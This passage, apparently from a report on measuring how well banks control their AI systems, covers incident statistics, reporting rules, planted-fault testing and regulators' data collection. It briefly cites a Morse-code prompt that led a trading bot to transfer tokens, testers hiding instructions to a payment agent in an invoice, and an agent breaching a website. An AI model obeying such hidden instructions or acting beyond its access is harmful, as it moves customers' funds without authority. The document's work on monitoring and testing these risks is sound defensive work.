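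Suppose the bank has ten known incidents. Staff contained six after 1, 1, 2, 4, 6 and 10 days. The other four are still open after 3, 5, 8 and 12 days. For each day on which staff contained an incident, the bank works out what share of the incidents still under observation remained open, then multiplies these shares together.

| Days since detection | Incidents under observation | Contained that day | Share remaining open that day | Estimated share open so far |
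|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 | 80% |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 70% |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 58% |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 44% |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 22% |

One open case is only three days old, so it counts in the first two rows and then drops out, leaving six incidents under observation on day 4. The estimated share of incidents still open falls below half on day 6, so the median time to contain is six days. Counting only the six contained incidents would give a median of three days.

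This method, called the Kaplan–Meier estimate, assumes that recent incidents will take about as long as older ones. It will be too optimistic if the response team has since become overloaded. It is also imprecise with so few cases, and the last row depends on only two incidents.

The bank can't use survival analysis this way for incidents that nobody has found, because it doesn't know they exist. But it can estimate their number from earlier quarters, much as insurers estimate claims for accidents that nobody has reported yet. If the bank has usually found about 60% of a quarter's incidents by the end of that quarter, and it had found six by March 31, it can estimate a total of 6 / 0.6, or ten.

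The estimate assumes that detection speed has not changed, which is doubtful at a bank that has just bought new monitoring tools or deployed a new kind of agent. It also leaves out incidents the bank never finds. Estimating how many faults the bank would miss requires a different method, such as planting test faults.

### Companion measures

The share of incidents that the bank finds through its own monitoring shows whether its controls catch incidents before customers have to complain. The bank should record suppliers' warnings separately, because they may reflect the supplier's monitoring and not its own. The share can also be misleading, because if the bank makes complaining harder, customers will report fewer incidents and the share will rise, even though the bank is missing more incidents.

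Dividing incidents by usage helps show whether incidents rose because systems got worse or because they were used more. If a bank has ten incidents in a quarter with 2 million AI decisions and 18 in a later quarter with 6 million, incidents rise by 80% but the rate falls from five to three per million decisions. The rate might have fallen only because the bank added millions of harmless decisions, such as sorting emails, so it should calculate the rate separately for each level of materiality. Small changes may also be due to chance. If a bank averages 12 incidents a quarter, a move from ten to 14 is well within ordinary variation.

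The share of material systems under live monitoring can reveal gaps in detection before an incident occurs. If 30 of the example bank's 40 high-materiality systems are monitored this way, the share is 75%, and faults in the other ten may go unnoticed until a customer complains or the next review falls due. A system should count only if automated checks run on its outputs and alert a named person who can restrict it or switch it off.

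### Why a rising count can be good news

Suppose 20 incidents occur in a quarter and the bank finds 30% of them, or six. It then installs better monitoring. The next quarter, 15 incidents occur and the bank finds 60% of them, or nine. The reported count has risen by half, although actual incidents have fallen by a quarter.

Better monitoring can also increase the average detection time at first. If a new tool uncovers a bias that has affected loan decisions for 400 days, that case will raise the average for incidents detected that month. A manager with a target for the average would have a reason not to look for old faults.

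Start dates and discovery methods help explain a rise in recorded incidents. If most of the extra incidents are old and the bank's own monitoring found them, detection has probably improved. The systems have probably become worse if most of the extra incidents are recent, customers found them, and the number of incidents per decision has also risen.

Surveys of companies are hard to interpret for the same reason. In a survey by the AI Index and McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The share rating their own incident response as "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%, and "needs improvement" rose from 13% to 21%. Their incident response may have become worse, or having more incidents may have led them to rate it more realistically. The other 92% include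 both organisations that had no incidents and organisations that had incidents but did not notice them.

### Incident reporting by financial firms

The deadlines for reporting serious incidents to financial regulators run from different starting points.

| Rules | First report | Final report | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU financial firms (DORA) | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | One month after the latest intermediate report | January 17, 2025 |
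| UK financial firms | 24 hours after deciding that the incident meets a threshold | 30 working days after resolution, for firms with fuller reporting duties | March 18, 2027 |
| UK payment providers | 4 hours after detection | 30 working days after resolution | March 18, 2027, replacing earlier rules with the same 4-hour deadline |

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers incidents in a firm's information and communication technology. Its technical standards classify these incidents by seven criteria: the clients, counterparties and transactions affected; damage to reputation; duration and downtime; geographical spread; data losses; the importance of the services affected; and economic cost. An incident is major if it affects a critical service and either passes the thresholds for at least two of the other criteria or involves malicious access to the firm's systems that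 may lead to data loss.

DORA's numerical thresholds include more than 10% of a service's clients affected, more than two hours of downtime for a service that supports a critical function, and costs above €100,000. A firm must send an intermediate report within 72 hours of its first report.

In the earlier example, an AI fraud filter disrupted card payments for five hours. That would be a major incident under DORA if it affected more than 10% of the bank's card customers. In the UK, the bank would have to judge how serious the disruption was, because the regulators decided against numerical thresholds. The FCA's *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026) explains that such thresholds would have to fit firms of very different sizes and kinds.

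The FCA, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Bank of England all issued final policy statements on March 18, 2026, as Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority now both define an operational incident as one that disrupts a service to someone outside the firm, or affects the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of that person's data. Under the FCA's thresholds, a firm reports an incident if it reasonably believes the incident risks causing intolerable harm to consumers, threatening the soundness of the firm or others in the market, or damaging market stability or confidence in the financial system. About 90% of the firms the FCA regulates will file one short form with ten required questions. The rest will update a longer form until the incident is over.

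For most UK firms, the 24-hour reporting limit starts when the firm decides that an incident is serious enough to report, not when it detects the incident. A bank that takes a week to classify an incident could still meet the limit, although the rules also expect it to report as soon as practicable. The FCA previously found that many firms reported incidents several days after detecting them. Banks should themselves track the time from detection to classification.

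The number of reports can also differ from the number of incidents. In the UK, several events with the same root cause can count as one incident, but each affected company in a banking group must file its own report. The new reporting rules don't cover near misses, although firms may still need to tell their supervisors about them in other ways.

The greater limitation for AI is that both regimes focus on disrupted services and compromised data or systems. A loan model that runs without interruption while wrongly refusing applicants may not meet either regime's definition of a reportable incident. A bank that counted only reportable incidents could miss many of the slow faults that are hardest to detect.

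### The common format for incident reports

Banks that operate in several countries may have to report the same incident in several formats. In April 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally, published a shared format called the *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)*. FIRE defines 87 items of information, of which 39 are optional. It doesn't set deadlines or specify which incidents firms must report, and each authority can choose whether to adopt it.

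FIRE includes much of the data a bank needs for the measures in this section. It records when an incident occurred, when the firm detected it, when services returned and when the firm closed the case. It also has fields for how the firm discovered the incident and what share of a service's users it affected. The UK regulators changed some of their questions to match FIRE more closely.

FIRE requires the time of occurrence only "if known", and if a firm leaves it blank, nobody can calculate how long detection took. The format also has no field for the time of containment. If a bank stops a faulty agent within an hour and restores the service three days later, FIRE would record only the restoration time, though the containment time might appear in the free-text description of the actions taken. A bank that uses FIRE internally should add a field for containment time and a range for uncertain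 start dates.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers some harms that financial rules may miss. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, usually their developers, to report serious incidents. These include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A credit model that illegally discriminates could therefore cause a serious incident even if it never stops working. Providers generally have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, with shorter deadlines for deaths and for the most widespread or disruptive cases.

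artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the start date as August 2, 2026, but an amendment passed in July 2026 changes when the duty takes practical effect. As *Article 113* now provides, the rules that classify stand-alone systems as high-risk and set their requirements apply only from December 2, 2027. Credit assessment is among the uses affected, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so the effective start date for a bank's credit model is December 2, 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, it is August 2, 2028. The law firm Pinsent Masons likewise listed incident reporting among the rules that EU lawmakers had agreed to delay.

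The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation on how to apply Article 73, but the final guidance had not appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* covered the amendment. National authorities will receive most incident reports, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that some will go to the EU's AI Office, which supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Anyone who wants an EU-wide total will have to combine these records.

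### Public databases of AI incidents

Until official reports accumulate, the most visible counts come from public databases. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The OECD's monitor, which collects news stories automatically in several languages, recorded a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026, when its six-month average was 326. These figures come from Stanford HAI, which attributes the difference between the two counts partly to how the databases collect cases. Human editors review each entry in the AI Incident Database, so it grows more slowly and is weighted towards prominent cases and English-language news.

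Neither database can be used to calculate an incident rate, because nobody knows how much AI use produced the incidents. Comparing the 55% rise in incidents with the 69% growth in the US government's count of its AI uses wouldn't show whether AI had become safer, because most of the incidents come from other kinds of use. TechRound reports a Cybernews analysis that counted 346 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, 179 of which involved deepfakes. Agencies' lists of AI uses don't include scams in which criminals imitate a celebrity to sell fake investments.

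The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This measure adjusts for the volume of AI news, but it depends on what journalists write about, so a surge of articles about AI stocks would lower it even if no system became safer.

The number of new entries also depends on where editors look. The AI Incident Database added 101 entries from August to October 2025, 108 from November to January, 109 from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July, judging by the entry numbers in Atherton's August 2026 roundup and the November 2025 and February 2026 editions. At least 15 of the latest 148 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton searched the local news there for earlier cases after noticing reports of fake election videos. In the August roundup, Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

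The same batch shows the bias from late discovery. At least 37 of the 148 entries have incident dates in 2025, equal to about a tenth of the 362 already counted for that year. One new entry concerns a wrongful arrest in June 2021, and a few have no date. Totals for recent years will therefore keep rising as editors find older cases, so comparing the latest year with an earlier one will tend to understate growth.

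The OECD's monitor uses a much broader definition of an incident than a bank would. It classifies Qantas's plan to cut 850 jobs while adopting AI as an incident, and a forecast of job losses in Germany over the next 15 years as a hazard, its term for an event that could plausibly lead to harm. Its dates can also reflect news coverage rather than the incident itself. It lists an OpenAI agent's June breach of an Australian health department website under November 10, when news coverage reported that Australia would create an AI regulator and require rapid incident reports.

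The databases are more useful for finding cases to check against a bank's own controls. An entry in Atherton's roundup describes a May 2026 incident in which someone reportedly used a Morse code prompt to make a trading bot transfer $200,000 in digital tokens. A bank with a payment agent can ask which of its monitors would detect such a transfer, who would receive the alert and how quickly that person could revoke the agent's access.

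## Testing whether the indicators reflect real control

To find out whether its monitors would catch a fraudulent transfer by a payment agent, a bank can send a harmless test transfer and see whether anyone notices. This is better evidence than asking staff which monitor would catch it, because the result doesn't depend on what staff believe or choose to write down. Most of the measures described so far, including utilisation, backlogs and detection times, come from records that the bank's own staff keep, and these measures can improve while control gets worse.

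### Measures that improve for the wrong reason

A measure becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to improve it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. This can happen even without cheating. A validator with several systems due by Friday will look less closely at each one, and a manager who wants to launch a system will easily find reasons to put it in a lower tier.

| Measure | How it can improve while control worsens | Check |
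|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | Staff move systems to a lower tier, which needs fewer hours | A second person re-rates a random sample without seeing the current tier |
| Known faults | Staff close findings without a working repair | A tester reopens a random sample of closed findings |
| Validations completed | Validators check less of each system | Another validator repeats a few validations without seeing the first report |
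| Incidents | Staff record incidents as complaints or near misses | A second person classifies a sample of the original records |
| Time to detect | Investigators choose a late start date | Someone else dates the start from the logs |

Suppose an outsider re-rates 60 of the example bank's 240 low-materiality systems and puts six of them in the medium tier. This suggests that about 10% of the low tier, or 24 systems, should be rated medium, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 20%. A medium system needs an average of 25 hours of review a year and a low one 2.5, so rating those 24 systems as low leaves out about 540 hours of work a year. Honest disagreements between raters should go in both directions. If the outsider would move nine of 60 medium systems up and only one down, pressure to save work is a likely explanation.

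Reopening a closed finding adds it back to the backlog. In the earlier example, the bank closed 16 faults in a quarter and had 49 left. If a retest of all 16 shows that four still cause errors, the true backlog is 53.

A bank can estimate how many faults a validation missed by having a second validator repeat it. Suppose the first validator finds 12 faults in a loan model, the second finds 15, and nine are on both lists. The first validator found 60% of the faults the second did, and the formula for unregistered systems gives an estimated total of 12 × 15 / 9 = 20 faults. The real total is probably higher, because both validators will tend to miss the subtle faults. Repeating four high-materiality validations a year, at 300 hours each, would take about 4% of the bank's capacity.

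Some systems launch without any proper validation to repeat. Open Banker, a banking commentary site, describes a product team that ships a new credit feature with informal sign-off while the formal risk assessment is eight weeks from completion. The piece gives no figures for how often this happens. A bank could track it by counting the systems that are live without full validation, as long as it doesn't treat informal sign-off as validation.

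To check the incident count, the second reader should start from the raw complaints, because the incident register contains only what somebody has already decided to call an incident. Suppose the bank recorded ten incidents in a quarter when customers made 1,000 complaints about AI systems. The reader checks 50 complaints at random and finds two that describe unrecorded incidents. That suggests there are about 40 such complaints in total, though the true number could be anywhere from 11 to 135 because the estimate rests on only two, and several may concern the same incident. Even so, finding two would justify reading several hundred more complaints.

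Someone outside the team should draw these samples after the quarter ends. If staff know in advance which files the checker will open, they can prepare those files and neglect the others.

### Planted faults

Planted faults test the controls themselves, whereas re-rating and repeated validations test the records. Testers slip a known error into the normal flow of work and see whether anyone catches it. They might have a copy of the payment agent propose the same invoice twice, or change one figure in the documents a validator receives. They keep a sealed list of what they planted and when, block any real payment or customer letter, and remove the fault if nobody finds it by a set date. They use the list to calculate the share of faults caught and the time to detection, which is harder to measure for real incidents because their exact start time is often unknown.

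Airports have long tested baggage screeners with fake threats. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called threat image projection, which many countries require. The system inserts a false image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray picture of a passenger's bag, and when the screener reports it, the system immediately shows that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

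Such tests matter because people are more likely to miss targets that are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* attributes this partly to searchers looking at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer.

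Professionals have the same problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. The 95% seems to come from covert US tests reported in 2015, in which investigators got mock weapons or explosives through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. That figure therefore reflects the whole checkpoint, including body searches, not just X-ray screening.

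The person who approves 1,000 payments a day at the example bank has a similar job. If two of those payments are wrong, errors are rarer than cancers in North American breast screening, which *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts at three or four per 1,000 women. A log showing that a person approved every payment is very weak evidence of how many errors that person would stop.

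*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between searches in which 1 to 30% of images contained a target and searches in which 40 to 60% did. People's ability to tell targets from other objects barely differed, but they were less willing to report a target when targets were rare. The drop in willingness was about 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large, and professionals did not differ significantly from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean that journals favoured striking results, so the true effect could be smaller.

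Planting extra targets helps people find other targets, but only those of the same kind. In the first of Becker and colleagues' experiments, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes in 250 ordinary images, 10% of which contained one. Adding 50 images that all contained a T, each followed by feedback, raised the share of Ts the students found in the ordinary images without a significant rise in false alarms.

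The second experiment had 160 participants and two targets, T and O. When the researchers planted only one target, people got no better at finding the other. In the third experiment, the researchers tracked the eye movements of 32 students, and detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. The students looked first at shapes that resembled the target the researchers had planted most often, but they did not look at more objects before giving up.

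A bank that plants only duplicate invoices may therefore train its approvers to find only duplicates. It should vary the faults and draw many of them from past incidents that staff found late. The experiments used students and letters, so the benefit may be much larger or smaller for approvers reading payment proposals.

A fourth experiment suggested that planting works by making targets seem more common, and not only through feedback. If so, planting faults changes the performance it is supposed to measure. A bank that plants many faults in one week of the year will overestimate its catch rate for the other 51. Planting a few faults every week gives a more representative figure and preserves any benefit of planting.

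Caruso and colleagues found that people became even less willing to report rare targets when they were told after every image whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that most images contained no target. A bank should therefore tell approvers which planted faults they caught or missed, but it shouldn't confirm each correct approval of the 998 payments that were fine.

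Planting test cases is not always the best use of effort. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. For a bank's largest payments, adding a second approver may be more useful than improving the tests given to a single approver.

### Calculating a catch rate

Suppose the example bank uses an AI tool to review its chatbot's replies to customers. Testers plant 40 faulty replies over a quarter, and the tool catches 28, or 70%. The standard error is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 40, about 7.2 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 56% to 84%. If the tool catches 32 of 40 the next quarter, the rise to 80% could easily be chance. To narrow the interval to ±5 points, the bank would need about 320 planted faults, which is practical for chatbot replies but not for loan models.

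The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many real faults got through. If the tool flagged 35 real faults that quarter, about 35 / 0.7 = 50 existed and 15 reached customers. With a catch rate between 56% and 84%, the number missed ranges from 7 to 28. This assumes the real faults were as hard to find as the planted ones.

The real faults in a bank's chatbot may well be harder to catch than the ones planted to test its checking tool. Suppose the tool caught 19 of 20 planted replies that quoted a wrong fee (95%), but only nine of 20 that gave accurate but misleading advice (45%). Its overall catch rate in the test would be 70%. If four fifths of the chatbot's real faults are misleading advice, the tool will catch only about 55% of all real faults. The bank should therefore report the catch rate for each kind of fault and weight the total by how common each kind is in its incident records.

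A tool that flagged every reply would catch all 40 planted faults, so the test also needs replies without faults. If the tool flags 25 of 500 such replies, its false alarm rate is 5%. In a batch of 10,000 replies, 50 of them faulty, it would raise about 533 flags, of which 35, or one in 15, would be correct. Staff would need about 27 hours to check them all at three minutes each. They would be looking for fairly rare faults among those flags, so the bank should test the tool and the staff together as well as separately.

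The planted faults have to change every quarter. Developers who know last quarter's faults can tune the tool to find them, which raises the score even if the tool gets no better at finding other faults.

Financial regulators already require a similar exercise for cyber defences. Under the EU's DORA, firms that authorities select must run a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, and the Bank of England has run a comparable scheme, CBEST, since 2014. Testers study how real criminals or hostile states attack such firms, then try the same methods on live systems without the defenders knowing about the test. A bank could include its AI in its next test, for example by having testers hide instructions to a payment agent in an invoice. But one test every three years produces a list of weaknesses rather than a catch rate, and simulated attacks will not reveal ordinary faults, such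 as a loan model reading some incomes as zero.

### Texas City and process safety

Planted faults show whether a control works at the time of the test. It is harder to establish whether routine indicators warn of serious harm. The best-known example of a badly chosen indicator comes from the oil industry.

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured about 180. Workers restarting a unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. A gauge showed the level below ten feet and falling while the liquid rose past 150 feet, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. Yet the refinery's injury rate in 2004 had been the lowest in its history, according to the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion.

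The injury rate mostly counted falls, cuts and similar accidents to individual workers. A refinery can reduce these with handrails and gloves without repairing faulty gauges. In January 2007, an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported on its examination of all five of BP's US refineries. It found that BP had mainly used injury rates to judge process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases), and that this had obscured the real risk. The panel also found that BP had sometimes failed to promptly correct faults found by its own audits and inspections, or to track the repairs to completion.

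After the explosion, safety bodies developed indicators tied to particular controls. In 2006 the UK's Health and Safety Executive published HSG254, a guide that pairs two kinds of indicator for each critical control. A leading indicator shows the state of the control before harm occurs, such as the share of alarms that staff tested on schedule. A lagging indicator shows failures of the control, such as how often an alarm did not sound when it should have. The two are much more useful together. If staff test every alarm on schedule and alarms still fail, the tests are poor or too infrequent.

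A bank can compare the share of reviews it completes on time with the number of serious faults that later appear in systems that passed. If both rise, its reviews have probably become shallower.

In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard, RP 754, with four tiers of safety indicators. The top two count more and less serious releases of dangerous material. The third counts near misses that tested a safety system, and the fourth covers how consistently routine safety work is done, such as whether inspections are overdue. Serious releases are too rare at one refinery to show a trend, but the lower tiers produce enough events to track monthly.

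Both documents explain why neglecting a control should lead to accidents, but they are guides to practice and do not show how well the indicators predict harm. Texas City also shows that frequent minor events are useful only if they share causes with the rare disaster. At a bank, near misses by a payment agent may warn of a large wrong payment, but spelling mistakes in chatbot replies almost certainly don't.

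### Growth, risk management and bank losses

Banks provide better statistics because large US banks report details of their operational losses to the Federal Reserve. These losses come from fraud, failed systems, processing errors and legal settlements. *Operational and Cyber Risks in the Financial Sector* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues) found that banks take more than a year on average to discover and recognise them, so an earlier indicator would be valuable.

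In *Haste Makes Waste*, Frame, McLemore and Mihov (2020) asked whether banks that grow quickly have larger operational losses. A later version of the paper covers 376,443 losses at 38 banks from 2001 to 2018, totaling $258 billion, or about 20% of the banks' net income. Asset growth one standard deviation higher was associated with 23.8% higher operational losses. This is the closest statistical parallel to the worry that AI use will outgrow control.

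The researchers tested whether growth caused the losses by looking at growth through mergers and by using an instrument, meaning something that affects a bank's growth and should affect its losses only through that growth. These tests make a causal link more plausible, though the second depends on that assumption. Vickery (2022), in a conference discussion of the paper, noted that the link held whether growth came from mergers or from the bank's existing business, and that it was stronger where executives had strong financial incentives or boards had few independent directors.

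Vickery also raised doubts because Frame and colleagues found lower losses relative to size at larger banks, whereas earlier research had found more operational risk at larger banks. The difference might come from modelling choices. Frame and colleagues compared each bank with itself over time but did not remove the effects of particular years. Many banks grew fast and took on bad practices in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, so part of the link between growth and losses could reflect that period. Frame and colleagues found no significant effect after 2010, possibly because regulation had become stricter.

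Another result is that the link between growth and losses came from the periods when banks added staff fastest, which is a problem for any measure based on headcount. New employees may need time to learn the work, or rapid hiring may simply coincide with the most hectic expansions. Either way, a bank that doubles both its AI and its validators cannot assume that its safety capacity has kept pace.

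One way to test an indicator of risk management is to check whether better scores are followed by smaller losses. *Operational Risk and Risk Management Quality* (Abdymomunov and Mihov, 2017) found that operational losses at US banks were linked to supervisors' assessments of the banks' risk management. This supports the use of expert assessment, but it is a correlation, and a supervisor who knows about a bank's recent losses may mark it down because of them.

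Curti and Migueis, in *The information value of past losses in operational risk*, made the most direct comparison of indicators. They used 300,549 losses of at least $20,000 each at 38 large US banks from 2000 to 2017 to test what best predicted a bank's total losses in the next quarter. Bank size, profitability and other financial and economic conditions explained about 70.1% of the variation. Adding the number of supervisory findings still open at the bank raised this only to 70.5%. Adding instead the frequency and average size of the bank's losses over the past year raised it to 79.6%, and adding both gave 79.8%.

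Open findings are similar to the backlog of known faults in an AI programme. They added some information about future losses, but much less than past losses did. The frequency of past losses was generally a better predictor than their average size, which a single huge loss can distort. A bank with 1% more losses over the past year could expect total losses about 0.8% higher in the next quarter. Curti and Migueis think past and later losses both reflect things that are hard to measure, such as the quality of a bank's controls and its appetite for risk. They do not argue that past losses cause later ones.

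Curti and Migueis also tested an index of how strong and independent a bank's risk managers are. The index comes from Ellul and Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2010), which used information on the 74 largest listed US banks. According to the abstract of the published version, banks with a higher index before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. But in Curti and Migueis's smaller sample for this test, the index did not significantly predict operational losses. An indicator can therefore predict one kind of harm but not another.

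Chernobai, Ozdagli and Wang, in *Business Complexity and Risk Management*, used the loosening of US banking rules between 1996 and 1999 as a natural experiment, which supports a causal claim better than a simple correlation would. Banks that became more complex had more frequent and larger operational failures. Curti, Fauver and Mihov (2023), in *Workforce Policies and Operational Risk*, found that banks with socially responsible workforce policies had lower losses relative to assets. Counts of systems and validators measure neither a bank's complexity nor how it treats its staff.

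The clearest lesson for AI is to record small incidents carefully, since their frequency may be the best available warning. A newly launched agent has no incident history, so until it does, a bank has to rely on planted faults, overdue work and the judgement of people who understand the system.

### Judgement and counts

Many experienced validators would object that this judgement is the whole job. A good validator may notice that a loan model's developers never considered what happens if interest rates fall, and counting reviews or findings would not reveal that omission. Worse, a bank that rewards validators for high counts may drive out the ones who are good at noticing such omissions.

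The objection is right about what the counts can measure, but a bank with 400 registered systems still has to decide where its best validators should look first. The counts can point them to the business line with the oldest open faults, or to the team whose systems never fail validation. Vickery similarly argues that research on bank growth may help supervisors decide where to send their limited staff.

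This defence holds only if the counts direct reviewers to the systems more likely to have serious faults, which a bank can test. It might use the indicators to choose 16 of the systems it reviews that year and pick another 16 at random from systems of similar materiality. If reviewers find serious faults in six systems from each group, the indicators did no better than random selection. The random reviews may also help validators find kinds of problems that no indicator covers.

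### Evidence on AI itself

None of the studies described here tests these indicators on AI systems. The loss data end in 2017 or 2018, before banks made much use of generative AI, and banks' seven categories of operational loss do not separate model failures from other failures. The evidence that utilisation, overdue reviews or slow repairs predict harm from AI is therefore indirect.

A bank can start collecting direct evidence from records it should already have. Suppose that 80 of its 400 registered systems have an overdue review on January 1, and that 40 incidents occur over the next year. If overdue reviews made no difference, those 80 systems would account for about a fifth of the incidents, or eight. If they account for 14, the excess is unlikely to be due to chance, which would produce 14 or more only about 2% of the time.

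The bank would still not know whether the late reviews caused the extra incidents. Validators may postpone reviews of the most complicated systems, which would fail more often anyway, so the bank should compare systems of similar materiality, age and usage. It should also finalize the list of overdue systems before the year begins. Otherwise, an incident might lead staff to postpone a review, and the late review would look like a warning sign of the incident that caused it.

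## Building an industry-wide measure from firms' data

One bank may need several years of incidents to learn whether overdue reviews predict harm. A regulator could find out sooner by pooling records from many banks. It could also work out whether control across the whole industry is growing as fast as AI use, which no single bank can see. For this it needs comparable figures from enough firms and a way to combine them that doesn't hide the worst cases.

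### What financial regulators collect

The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) describes how authorities track AI in finance. It draws on an early 2025 survey with 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents survey firms, and many also use public data. Over a third of those with supervisory powers have regular or occasional supervisory reporting on AI. Fewer than half of respondents collect data annually, and none do so more often.

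The Board suggests about 25 indicators. Some measure a subject directly, and others are proxies that give indirect evidence where direct data are hard to get.

| Subject | Examples of indicators |
|---|---|
| Adoption (direct) | Inventories of AI uses by activity, type of AI and materiality; share of institutions using AI |
| Adoption (proxy) | AI patent applications; AI-related jobs; technology spending |
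| Dependence on suppliers | Share of AI applications from third parties; number of critical services that rely on one provider |
| Similar behaviour in markets (proxy) | Number of firms using each common model or data source |
| Cyber risk | AI-related attacks; internal incidents; incidents at suppliers |
| Model risk and governance | AI's share of model inventories; trends in supervisory findings; degree of automated decision-making |
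| Fraud and disinformation | Cases involving generative AI; customer complaints |

A regulator that adopted the whole list would know a lot about how much AI each firm uses and whom it depends on, but little about the firm's ability to control its AI. The list has no indicators for validators, hours of control work, backlogs or time to detect problems, partly because the Board's purpose was to find threats to financial stability.

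The trend in supervisory findings comes closest to measuring control, but it depends on how many inspections the regulator does. If inspectors record 30 findings at 20 banks one year and 50 findings at 40 banks the next, total findings rise by two thirds while findings per bank fall from 1.5 to 1.25. Even the rate per bank is hard to interpret if inspectors visit the banks that worry them most.

### Choosing a source

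| Source | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary survey | Quick to launch and easy to change | Firms with weak controls may not reply |
| Mandatory return | Covers every firm the regulator chooses | Firms bear the cost and may report what looks best |
| Inspection findings | Someone outside the firm has seen the evidence | Covers few firms, usually not chosen at random |
| Public proxies | Frequent and free for firms | Rarely show what the AI does or who checks it |

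Public proxies are the weakest of these for measuring control. The US Census Bureau publishes survey figures every two weeks on whether businesses use AI to produce goods and services, much more often than any financial regulator collects data. But the Financial Stability Board notes that the survey covers the largest financial institutions unevenly, and that including many small firms can hide how much large ones use AI.

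Patents can also give the wrong trend in AI use. The largest US banks filed more than 1,400 AI patent applications over ten years, but AI's share of their patents levelled off in the last three years. This is weak evidence that their use of AI levelled off too, because a bank that buys an AI system has no reason to patent it.

A regulator might use job adverts as a rough proxy for capacity by comparing vacancies for validators with vacancies for AI developers. But a vacancy may mean either that a bank is expanding its validation team or that it can't fill a post.

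A mandatory return is the best basis for tracking control, provided the regulator checks some of the answers. Suppose 90% of firms report that they monitor all their high-materiality systems. Inspectors pick 20 of these firms at random and confirm the claim at 14 of them, or 70%. The corrected share is about 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, with a 95% range of roughly 43 to 77%. The range is wide, but even its upper end is well below the reported 90%.

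Voluntary surveys are still useful for new subjects, where the regulator doesn't yet know what to ask. One authority told the Financial Stability Board that it got a very high response rate because its questions were simple and firms with little to report could finish quickly.

### Which firms and how often

A few firms account for much of the AI use in finance, so a regulator can cover much of it by collecting data from those firms. In a 2026 UK survey, the ten firms with the most AI systems had 43% of all systems reported, while almost half of respondents had ten or fewer (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

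Suppose an industry has 20 large firms and 480 small ones. The regulator could require every large firm and 60 randomly chosen small ones to report their AI systems. Each small firm in the sample then represents eight. If the 60 report a total of 300 systems, the regulator can estimate that all 480 have about 2,400. The regulator should include small firms even if they have little of the industry's AI, because they may be the least able to check it.

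Annual data are too infrequent for large firms with fast-growing AI use. If the example bank's workload kept growing by 15% a quarter and its capacity by 5%, utilisation would rise from 96% to 138% between one annual return and the next. With quarterly returns, the regulator would see it pass 100% in the second quarter. Quarterly returns from the 20 large firms and annual returns from the 60 small firms would total 140 a year, compared with 500 if every firm filed one annual return.

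### Definitions that firms can share

The Financial Stability Board found that some firms describe a model they bought and then modified as "third-party", while others call it "internally developed". Two banks with identical systems can therefore report different levels of dependence on suppliers. A regulator can avoid this by using three categories: bought, bought and modified, and built in-house.

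Materiality is harder to standardise, because it depends on how each firm uses a system. Authorities that collect data on it tend to rely on firms' own ratings. To compare those ratings, the regulator could send every firm the same ten short descriptions of AI systems and ask for a rating of each. If one bank rates six as high and another only two, the regulator knows their reported counts of high-materiality systems are not comparable. It can then clarify the definition or adjust the figures.

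The return itself can be short.

| Item | What it measures |
|---|---|
| AI systems in use, by materiality and autonomy | Adoption |
| Systems with a full, up-to-date validation, by materiality | Extent of checking |
| Hours of control work due and hours available | Utilisation |
| Overdue hours, and age of the oldest high-materiality item | Backlog |
| Incidents by quarter of origin, with times to detect and contain | Detection and containment |
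| Supplier and underlying model of each high-materiality system | Shared dependencies |

Each firm should also estimate its inventory coverage.

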